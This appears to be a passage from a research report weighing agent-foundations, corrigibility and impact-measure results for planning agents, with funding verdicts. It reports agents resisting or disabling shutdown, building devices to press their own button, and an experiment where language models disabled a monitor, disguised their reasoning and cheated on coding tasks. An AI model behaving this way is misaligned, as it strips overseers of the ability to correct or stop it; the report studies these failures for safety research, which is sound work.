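If the planner treats the other robot's choice as fixed, it loses less by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other robot does (0 instead of 1, or 3 instead of 5). The other robot makes the same calculation, so both lose 3 when they could have lost 1. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should take into account that its twin will probably choose as it does. Warehouse operators may need an answer soon, because they are likely to run hundreds of robots with identical software.

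Researchers can test this case now by running two copies of a small planner in a shared environment. A designer could also simply penalize each robot for the total cost to the fleet. The general problem of building an agent that reasons correctly about itself has no comparable fix, and the results on AIXI don't suggest that one is close.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The last group of results began with a theorem from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, whatever its design, must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of long goals. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the model just by setting the agent goals and watching what it does.

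The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a door opens it. We ask the agent to push the door 100 times and either have it open at most 30 times or have it open more than 30 times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. We then repeat the question with other numbers in place of 30. If the agent switches goals at about 40, it behaves as though the door opens about 40% of the time.

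The precise result concerns the probability P that an action a in state s leads to state s′. Let n be the number of subgoals the agent can complete in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, so that it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives:

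| Number of subgoals | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.0015 |

The last column matters most for safety. Even with 1,001 subgoals, the possible error for a one-in-a-thousand accident is larger than the accident's probability, so we couldn't tell whether the agent had learned about it.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees each state in full and doesn't choose at random, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last assumption excludes irreversible events, such as a broken vase or a person's death, which a safety team would most like to ask about. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method reveals nothing about an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

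In a test of a simpler version of the algorithm, on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is encouraging, although the environment was very small.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment. Random choice weakens the guarantee, raising the largest error from 0.07 to about 0.12 with 101 subgoals, a 10% failure rate and P = 0.5. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

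A planning agent already has a separate world model that developers can run, so the theorem adds less there than it does for a language-model agent or for Dreamer's trained actor. It could still provide a useful check. If the probabilities implied by a planner's behaviour differ from those in its world model, something else may be influencing its choices, such as a learned habit or a poor search. That comparison requires states that people can name and much longer goals than today's planners can handle.

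### Does the research ever reach engineering?

In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (August 2025), Alex Altair tries to explain why people in his field seldom run experiments. They want to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for experiments. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only the right concepts. Computer scientists developed much of the theory of computation before they had computers, and he hopes researchers can develop a theory of agents in a similar way.

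An anonymous critic replied to the essay that most elegant mathematics never has a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. The theory of computation may be one of those exceptions, since many ideas that seem clear never get a clean definition. The critic also pointed out that theories can be tested on both people and language models. A theory that applies to neither might not apply to the first dangerous AI system either, particularly if that system is as messy inside as today's networks.

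Another commenter, aysja, listed ideas that began with thought rather than experiment, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity. Most experiments also lead nowhere, and a few successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that theories like Einstein's lasted because people went on to test them. For a funder, that reply is stronger than the list because it addresses how anyone would find out that a theory was wrong.

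Altair said in the *Agent foundations* discussion that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply the theory once he has one. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. A third commenter compared the field to string theory and asked for predictions about existing systems. Wyeth answered that he had predicted language models would, without special training, do fairly well at approximating an ideal predictor from the theory behind AIXI. Apparently they do, though he called the evidence very loose.

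The critic also mentioned that Wentworth's one attempt to turn his theory quickly into a practical product failed. This is a fair warning about natural latents, but one failure is weak evidence about a different application, and translating a cost function is closer to what the theorem covers than most products would be.

Even some people in the field would direct new recruits elsewhere. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that an additional person would do more good by slowing down AI, though its author continues with theory because of a personal advantage in it. A participant in the discussion of *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* also ranks regulation far above both theoretical and practical safety work.

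Planning agents weaken Altair's case for doing without experiments. He says current AI models don't show what he is trying to understand, but a small planner has an explicit cost function, a world model and a search procedure, and it takes almost no compute to run. Such tests can't answer some questions about much more capable agents. For the other questions, a funder can reasonably ask a theorist what result on a small planner would change their mind.

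### Verdicts

The lead times below are judgements. The best evidence for long lead times is that people are still working on tiling twelve years after the 2013 paper.

| Group | Needs an explicit objective? | Needs known states or exact optimisation? | Testable on small planners now? | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a goal's meaning | Yes | De Blanc's method needs a list of states; natural latents don't | Yes | Months for rotations, several years for larger changes | Develop now |
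| Trusting a successor | Mostly | The original version needs formal proof; Demski's work doesn't | Only simple cases | Ten years or more | Keep alive at low cost |
| Limited computation and a wrong model | Kosoy's work does; logical induction doesn't | Many regret bounds need simple environments | Worst-case planning, yes; logical induction, no | Five years or more | Keep Kosoy's work alive at low cost; logical induction can wait |
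| Agents inside their environment | Partly | The results on AIXI assume unlimited computation | Copies and self-damage, yes | Ten years or more | Keep alive at low cost |
| Recovering a world model | No, but testers must be able to set goals | Yes, a finite list of states | Only in tiny worlds | One to three years | Wait |

Recovering a world model can wait because it is also useful for language-model agents, and ordinary alignment budgets can therefore pay for it. The two groups of results with the longest lead times would be candidates for more money if anyone knew how to spend it well. For now, they mainly need a few people who understand the work and can teach it. Demski and Garrabrant have worked on both, so a funder may be able to support both by paying the same people.

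Preserving a goal's meaning when learned features change deserves more work, because every planner whose cost function depends on such features will face the problem and a useful experiment would be cheap. Researchers could train pairs of small planners on different data, write a safety penalty for one, translate it to the other and count how often it applies in the wrong situations. They should start with simple rotations, then add objects and sensors that the first planner never had. If a few hundred labelled images are always enough to repair the translated penalty, the theory can go back to low-cost maintenance. If repairs fail once the second planner knows more than the first, theorists will have specific failures to explain while the planners are still harmless.

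## Corrigibility and shutdown: which results planning agents could use

A planning agent's search tends to reject changes to its cost function, and corrigibility research looks for objectives that avoid this. Nearly all of this research studies the simplest correction, switching the agent off, and most of it assumes an objective that designers can edit. Planning agents have such an objective, but their world model must also supply the quantities that the proofs assume.

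*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference from theorems about power-seeking to the claim that agents will avoid shutdown. But developers can swap a planner's cost function in a minute, and a planner that predicts the swap has a reason to prevent it.

### A fixed price for shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent with a shutdown button and ask for one utility function (a cost function with the sign reversed) that meets five conditions:

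1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) uses a shutdown button as a small model of correction in general, not as a design for real robots. The paper sets five conditions for a utility function but offers no utility function that meets them all.

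The obvious attempt is to give the agent a fixed penalty for being shut down. Take the robot that gets a penalty of 1 for every step that a cup is off its shelf. Its total penalty is 4 if it is left alone and 6 if it blocks the switch first. Suppose the designers replace that total with a fixed penalty K whenever somebody switches the robot off. If K is above 6 and the operator is about to press the button, the robot does better by blocking the switch. If K is below 4, it does better by provoking the operator into pressing the button. Setting K to 5 avoids both problems, but only for this cup. If the cup is so far away that the total would be 9, the robot would rather be shut down. If the cup is so close that the total would be 1, or 3 with blocking, the robot blocks the switch when the operator is about to press the button.

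*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) found the same weakness in a small simulation. A "child" agent earns its own reward and a separate reward for care. Requests from a supervising "mother" interrupt the child's own reward, and the child can switch her off. In the training environment, switching her off becomes the better choice once the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times the child's own reward. When the researchers set the child's own reward at 6, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs under some versions of the training, and almost never did so under others. They conclude that the reward for care would have to grow with the child's own reward.

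### Utility indifference

Utility indifference makes the price move with the agent's prospects. Let U_N be the normal utility function, U_S one that rewards shutting down, and a₁ the agent's first action. Soares and colleagues define

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does,

with the correction term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent gains nothing by preventing one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it gains nothing by causing one. After the button is pressed, f is constant and the agent maximizes U_S. Before that, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will press the button, so the robot compares 4 with 6 and leaves the switch alone.

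The robot also does nothing to keep the switch working. If the switch's cable is loose and fixing it takes one step, the robot compares 4 steps with 5 and leaves the cable loose. If a shortcut to the shelf would tear the cable out and save a step, it compares 3 steps with 4 and takes the shortcut. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not sacrifice anything, however small, to change the chance of a press.

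Successors have the same problem. In one example, an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site could, with slightly more effort, make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. It never makes that effort, however large a penalty U_S assigns to machines that keep running, because the correction term cancels the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists among the aims of this research an agent that wants to preserve its switch even when it can modify itself, but the formula doesn't achieve this.

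The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

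A planner that predicts a single next state, as LeWorldModel does, doesn't assign a probability to a button press, so it can't compute f as written. Its developers could instead run the world model with the simulated button held unpressed. This would also remove the incentive to build the arm, since the simulated coin would land tails half the time whatever the agent builds. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help here. But developers would need to find the button in the latent state, and a world model trained only on what happened can't always predict what would have happened otherwise. Even a perfect simulation wouldn't solve the problems of the loose cable and the building site.

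### Deferring because people know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch working. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human stops it, the action was probably bad, so asking first served the robot's objective better than acting at once.

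Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

| Human error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
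|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 3 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

The robot no longer gains by deferring once the human's error rate reaches 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. The same rule holds whenever the robot thinks the action is good with a probability p of at least one half. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, where e is the human's error rate, so the robot defers only while e is less than 1 − p. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good therefore defers only to people who err less than 1% of the time.

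Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot sometimes shouldn't defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model a less harmful kind of error, in which people are wrong mostly when little is at stake, but the direction of the result stays the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational. The incentive to defer is therefore strongest in an inexperienced agent and weakens as the agent learns, at roughly the time people start to need it.

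Planners with one written cost function don't get even the early benefit, because they have no uncertainty about what to minimise. Training several candidate cost functions on human ratings and averaging them isn't enough. The average value of the action above is 2, so a planner that treats the human's decision as an event with a 60% chance of approval would value deferring at only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and would act at once. To get the benefit, a planner has to keep the candidates separate and treat a press as evidence about which one is right.

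The planner's search also has to change. It looks for one fixed sequence of actions, which can't express "ask, then go ahead only if the answer is yes". The planner replans after every step, so it can react to an answer, but it doesn't account for the answer's value when deciding whether to ask. Engineers know how to search over branching plans, but this takes much more computation.

Soares and colleagues also objected that uncertainty about its goal may not stop an agent from resisting correction. Suppose an agent is instructed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist people who tried to stop it drugging everyone, because by its own rule they are mistaken about what to measure. The same problem arises with a set of candidate cost functions whenever all the candidates share an error.

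### When a good assistant doesn't ask

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

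| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 7/4. So even a perfectly rational human who shares the assistant's goals does better if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

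Obvious ways to make an assistant defer more can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant defers less when the human is better informed, and others in which it defers less when it can send a slightly longer message. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is one of the best policies.

This gives the work on reading latent states a second use. A planner that observes a factory through its own sensors and stores its observations as unlabelled numbers is close to Garber and colleagues' worst case. If developers can decode those numbers for the operator before she decides, the planner has less reason to bypass her.

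In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) challenges two other assumptions. One is that the robot learns the person's true preferences from her answer. In his example, an assistant thinks that booking a hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the user says yes 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking therefore gains only 0.5. If the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, and the incentive to ask disappears once m exceeds about 1.2%.

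The other assumption is that the robot values information. Agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly never lose by learning something for free. But agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use ranges of probabilities, sometimes prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead them. Correct updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible agent should doubt that it will always update correctly.

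Neth's argument raises a problem for the recommendation from agent foundations to plan for the worst case over several world models. Such planning belongs to the family of rules that can make an agent avoid information. Researchers who develop cautious planning should check whether their planner still asks for information.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states, with the agent choosing at each one whether to act or to ask. The agent asks because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because it is uncertain about the human's rewards. That is easier to build into a planner, since designers can penalize acting without asking, but it brings back the problem of setting the right penalty.

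### No preference about how long to run

Another approach drops the requirement that an agent rank every pair of futures. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley cites theorems, by Soares and colleagues and by himself, that make precise the difficulty of building a useful agent with a working shutdown button. He proposes that an agent have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would rather shelve the cup than leave it on the floor if both runs last ten steps, but would have no preference between a run of three steps and a run of ten. This differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two runs will prefer one of them if that run is slightly improved, whereas an agent without a preference will still have none.

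A planner could approximate this by fixing a weight for each possible run length in advance, then minimising the weighted average of the expected costs at each length. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to runs of three and ten steps. If it goes straight to the shelf, its costs are 3 and 4, averaging 3.5. If it blocks the switch first, they are 3 and 6, averaging 4.5. Blocking the switch makes the longer run more likely, but this doesn't lower the average because the weights don't change.

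Thorstad describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds, simple environments made of squares. An agent could prolong a game by stepping on a button. The training reward encouraged agents to bring about each possible game length equally often and to collect as many coins as that length allowed. The agents came close to the best possible score on both. They prolong some games and not others, so the result is evidence that they don't favour longer games, which is a weaker property than obedience.

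*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) objects that the approach can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. The second objection would matter in a planner. If the operator will certainly press the button at step three, half of the robot's score still comes from an imagined run of ten steps, so the robot might start something it can't finish, such as heating a pan of oil. The world model would also have to predict those ten steps accurately, although such runs almost never occur. Engineers would first need to give the planner a notion of run length, because a planner with a fixed horizon always imagines the same number of steps.

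### Free refusals that the agent never uses

Hudson's own proposal turns almost any goal into a corrigible version of itself. First, the designer gives the agent the ability to refuse an update, including a shutdown, at no cost. Disabling the switch becomes a waste of effort, because refusing is free. Then the designer changes the reward, so that each action earns what the agent predicts it would earn if it refused updates, whether it refuses or not. Finally, the agent gets a small bonus δ for accepting. In symbols, the new reward for base action a is

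Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it doesn't,

where Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before the action takes effect, and it looks no further ahead than that one reward. It therefore has nothing to gain by protecting its goal for later.

With a bonus of 0.1, the robot's choices look like this if the operator is about to press the button:

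| Plan | Actual cost | Cost after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve the cup, refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Shelve the cup, accept shutdown | 10 | 3.9 |
| Block the switch first, refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Block the switch first, accept shutdown | 6 | 5.9 |

The robot now goes straight to the shelf and lets the operator stop it. Hudson proves that, under some conditions, the transformed goal loses no performance until an update arrives, and that no other corrigible goal does better on the original task. The transformed goal also gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its own goal.

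The first experiment used a gridworld in which one square on the way to the goal sent an authorised shutdown signal 90% of the time and another sent an unauthorised one. Each square had a button that disabled it. Hudson trained each version of the agent 64 times. The transformed agent accepted the authorised shutdown in 89% of runs when both squares were active and in 92% when only the authorised one was, which is about as often as the signal arrived. Every other version did so in less than 10% of runs. When the authorised square was off, the transformed agent always reached its goal.

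The most useful comparison for engineers is with an agent that could not refuse a shutdown signal. It often learned to stop the signal from being sent, pushing the button that disabled authorised shutdown in 63% of runs in one environment and 80% in the other. Wiring a planner's off switch directly into the hardware may therefore not be enough if its designers ignore the objective.

In the second gridworld, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change to its goal. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted an update in 98% of runs, and an agent with a large reward for accepting updates did so in 96%. But the agent rewarded for updates sometimes walked past ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, so that somebody would update it.

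Hudson also described the transformed goal in words to three language models. Hudson gave them coding tasks they could pass only by cheating and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to about 0.1%, but they still cheated in about 92% of cases.

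The gridworld agents were actor-critic networks, like the acting part of Dreamer, and Cullen and colleagues' agents also learned policies. Neither test covers a planner, which could fail differently because its search may find a way around the switch that no agent tried in training. But a planner can calculate Q instead of learning it. Its developers would run the world model on futures in which no update ever takes effect, score the results with C, and build the planner to accept updates regardless. This is very close to utility indifference with the button held unpressed, and it also depends on accurate predictions of unusual futures.

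The proof has gaps that a planner might find. Hudson notes that nothing discourages an action that prevents updates without leaving the agent worse off, so developers have to make sure that disrupting the update channel always leaves it at least slightly worse off. The robot's shortcut through the cable leaves it better off, because it saves a step. Hudson accepts that an agent may disable shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests combining corrigibility with incentives for caution. To discourage agents from creating incorrigible successors, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that do so and penalises them heavily. For software agents, the list might start with training a network on an incorrigible goal, but there is no such list for a robot whose actions are joint movements.

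### Putting the switch first

Thornley's and Hudson's proposals, like utility indifference, give an agent no reason to repair the loose cable in its shutdown switch, because all three work by making the agent stop caring whether people can shut it down. An agent that repairs its own switch has to care whether the switch works, and designers then have to decide how much it should care.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the agent's objectives, with safety above the task, so no amount of success at the task makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked objective. The value placed on shutdown therefore no longer needs to track the agent's prospects. For example, a robot that ranks keeping its off switch working above shelving a cup will spend a step on the switch's cable, however urgent the cup is.

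Strict rankings work poorly with learned predictions. Suppose the world model gives the switch a 99.912% chance of working if the robot stands guard beside it, and 99.911% if the robot goes to shelve the cup. Under a strict ranking, the robot stands guard all day because of a difference that is probably noise. Soares and colleagues also worried that an agent told to preserve shutdown above all else might waste its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

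Engineers could treat small differences in the probability that the switch works as ties, but the planner makes a new plan at every step, so the losses can accumulate. If each plan may reduce that probability by 1% of its current value, after 100 steps it could fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. The allowance would have to cover the whole deployment, so something outside the planner would have to track how much has been used.

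More basically, Soares and colleagues object to writing such terms at all. An agent that would benefit from deceiving its operators, but is penalized for "deception", will search for ways to mislead them that the definition doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The warning applies most directly to planners, because they run exactly this kind of search. The problem is smaller if the task objective gives the agent no reason to resist. Designers could therefore use Hudson's transformation to remove the reason to block the switch, and one high-ranked term to make the agent maintain the switch.

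### Corrigibility as the whole goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the task objective altogether. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Such an agent would shelve the cup because its principal (the person it answers to) asked it to, and would repair the cable because the principal might need the switch. It would have no other goal that shutdown could frustrate. In theory, this covers all five conditions better than any of the other proposals.

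The evidence on corrigibility is thin. Harms told Wilbin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed, meaning no benchmarks, training runs or papers that tested the idea. In *AI corrigibility debate*, Harms defends corrigibility as the most plausible way to build superintelligence without losing control. Jeremy Gillen doubts that an early attempt at it would make a superintelligence behave better.

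Harms has since written that some parts of the proposal look bad or need a serious update, partly because of conversations with Gillen and John Wentworth. The discussion that followed covered the mathematical version, the feedback developers would use to correct mistakes, and the image of a "basin of attraction", in which an almost corrigible agent helps people remove its remaining flaws. A sympathetic reader thought the pull towards corrigibility was weaker and less reliable than the image suggested, but still important. The reader also saw the feedback problem as a criticism of how developers train AI today, not of the proposal.

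Potham and Harms wrote about foundation models, large pretrained networks such as language models. Those networks were trained on a great deal of text about obedience, delegation and abuse of power. A planner without a language model lacks that background, so somebody would have to write a cost function for how well a person can correct it. One rough measure would be how many of a hundred different instructions the planner could still carry out after each plan. But the planner could score well even if its principal were frightened, misinformed or asleep. Corrigibility is the hardest of the objectives discussed here to write as a function of a latent state.

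### Buttons, people and successors in a latent state

Designers can quickly add any of these terms to C, but a term works only if the latent state represents what it refers to. Prediction training doesn't guarantee this.

The button is the easiest part, but a planner trained on recordings in which nobody presses it may not represent it. A planner that doesn't represent the button won't resist shutdown, but it also won't avoid the cable. Recordings usually stop when the robot does, so they don't show the room after a shutdown. Developers would need outside cameras that keep running and many deliberate presses at different moments. They would also have to find the button in the model again after every retraining.

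People are harder to model. The off-switch game's result holds only if the planner's model captures how a person's decision to switch it off depends on whether the plan is good for her. A planner that learns only that operators press the button more often when they are nearby will learn to avoid them. Models of human error also need examples of people making mistakes, and the mistakes that matter most are rare.

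None of these proposals handles successors well. The model would have to recognise actions that start a new agent, such as copying files to another machine, and predict whether that agent would obey. The same problem stops a planner from evaluating a more capable successor by simulation, and more data on shutdowns won't solve it.

### Verdicts

All of these proposals except Harms's start from an explicit objective, though Hudson's also worked as a prompt. The lead times are judgements and exclude the successor problem, which could easily take ten years.

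| Proposal | What a planner could use now | What must be rebuilt | Lead time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The correction term, computed with the button held unpressed | Protection of the switch | Months | Keep as a baseline for tests |
| Off-switch game | The comparison between human and machine error | Separate candidate costs, branching plans and a model of human mistakes | Two to five years | Keep alive at low cost |
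| Same-length preferences | Fixed weights for each length of run | A representation of being off, and predictions for very unlikely runs | One to two years | Test now |
| Corrigibility transformation | Scoring plans as if updates could be refused for free | Hudson's learned critic, replaced by the world model | About a year | Develop now |
| Ranked objectives | One term for a working switch, ranked above the task | Exact ranking, replaced by a limited allowance for error | One to three years | Develop the single term now |
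| Corrigibility as the only goal | Very little without a language model | A measure of people's power to correct the agent | Five years or more | Leave to language-model budgets |

The first experiment should put a small planner in a copy of Hudson's first gridworld, with the switch, the shortcut and the loose cable all inside its planning horizon. Researchers could count how often the planner blocks the switch, breaks it by accident, and spends a step on a repair. If Hudson's transformation fails there, the likely cause is the world model's predictions of futures without updates, and money should go to improving those predictions before more proofs. If it succeeds, the next test is to let the planner start a second copy of itself that has no switch.

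Research on successor agents needs different funding. Soares and colleagues called the shutdown problem wide open in 2015, and the only real progress these proposals make on successors assumes we have a list that nobody can write. The work overlaps heavily with research on tiling agents, so the same few theorists could continue both lines of research.

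## Impact measures and limited optimisation: which results planning agents could use

An agent built to Hudson's design can still tear out its own shutdown cable by accident, so Hudson suggests adding incentives for caution. Impact measures are one way to do this. They penalise an agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Other methods limit how hard, or how far ahead, the agent searches for the best action. These methods look well suited to planning agents because developers can edit a planner's cost function and search directly. But most early experiments on impact measures used tiny worlds with a perfect simulator, while a planner has only a learned model that is slightly wrong.

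### The price of a vase

Suppose a robot can reach a shelf in two steps by walking through a vase or in four by going around it. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The designer adds another penalty, λ·D, where D is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The total penalty is then 2 + λ for the short route and 4 for the detour, so the robot goes around when λ is above 2.

This designer knew about the vase, but an impact measure has to produce D without a list of the things that matter. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits the problem into choosing a baseline state and choosing a measure of how far the actual state deviates from it. The paper also points out that some tasks require damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. If failing to make the omelette lowers the robot's score by 10 and breaking the eggs has a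 D of 1, the robot still cooks as long as λ is below 10. Any λ between 2 and 10 therefore works for both the vase and the omelette. If the detour around the vase took twelve extra steps, no single value would work for both.

Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

D = (1/|S|) · Σ over s in S of max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

Here S is the set of all states, s_t is the current state and s′ is the baseline. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It is 1 if x and y are the same state, falls as more steps are needed, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y.

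In a room with one vase, breaking it puts half of all states out of reach, namely those in which the vase is whole. If we ignore travel time, D is 0.5, and λ has to exceed 4 before the robot takes the detour. With several vases, each further breakage halves the number of states still reachable, so D is 0.5 after one, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred, and theirs does, but it adds little penalty for breaking another vase once the robot has broken several. They suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

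Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

D(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ is doing nothing. With three invented goals, the calculation for breaking the vase might look like this:

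| Auxiliary goal | Value after waiting | Value after breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the vase on the table | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Stand by the door | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Collect pottery fragments | 3 | 7 | 4 |

The changes add up to 12 and the values after waiting to 20, so D is 0.6. The auxiliary goals don't have to include what people want. Turner and colleagues bet that an action which affects many arbitrary goals will usually affect the right one too. In their small worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough.

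### Compared with what?

Measuring impact against the agent's starting state, the obvious baseline, fails wherever the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. On a scale from 0 (unwanted behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent penalised using either measure with this baseline scored 0 because of what they call interference: it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it.

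A baseline in which the agent never acts prevents interference but causes a different failure, offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Without a penalty it scored 0.98. With the usual form of relative reachability it scored 0, because it saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. In both tests, a badly chosen baseline made the agent perform worse than it did with no penalty.

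The best baseline so far is stepwise inaction, which compares each action with waiting for one step. A vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt hasn't broken yet, so the agent has to simulate both futures for a while to count delayed damage. Even this baseline relies on waiting being harmless. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

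Turner and colleagues tested the design choices in five gridworlds. Each has one thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | None |
| The same, counting only losses | Off switch |
| The same, compared with the starting state | Off switch, pallet |
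| The same, compared with never acting | Vase |
| Relative reachability, original version | Off switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

The off switch shows why gains in options count as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown gains options, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalise the escape. A measure that also counts gains treats staying on, when the agent would otherwise have been off, as a large change. This offers some protection in the case of the robot with the loose cable, but only when the robot's world model predicts that somebody will press the button. The same measure would also penalise the robot for repairing the cable just before a press.

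All but two of the agents in Turner and colleagues' comparison were planners that looked nine steps ahead, so these results are more relevant to planning agents than most classical evidence is. But the planners had perfect models, and both teams had help choosing λ. Krakovna and colleagues chose it separately for each test from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and that the designer of a household robot would not have. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task that ended the run, because ending the run reduced every auxiliary value to zero.

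### SafeLife

SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and thought impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli did some of that research in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

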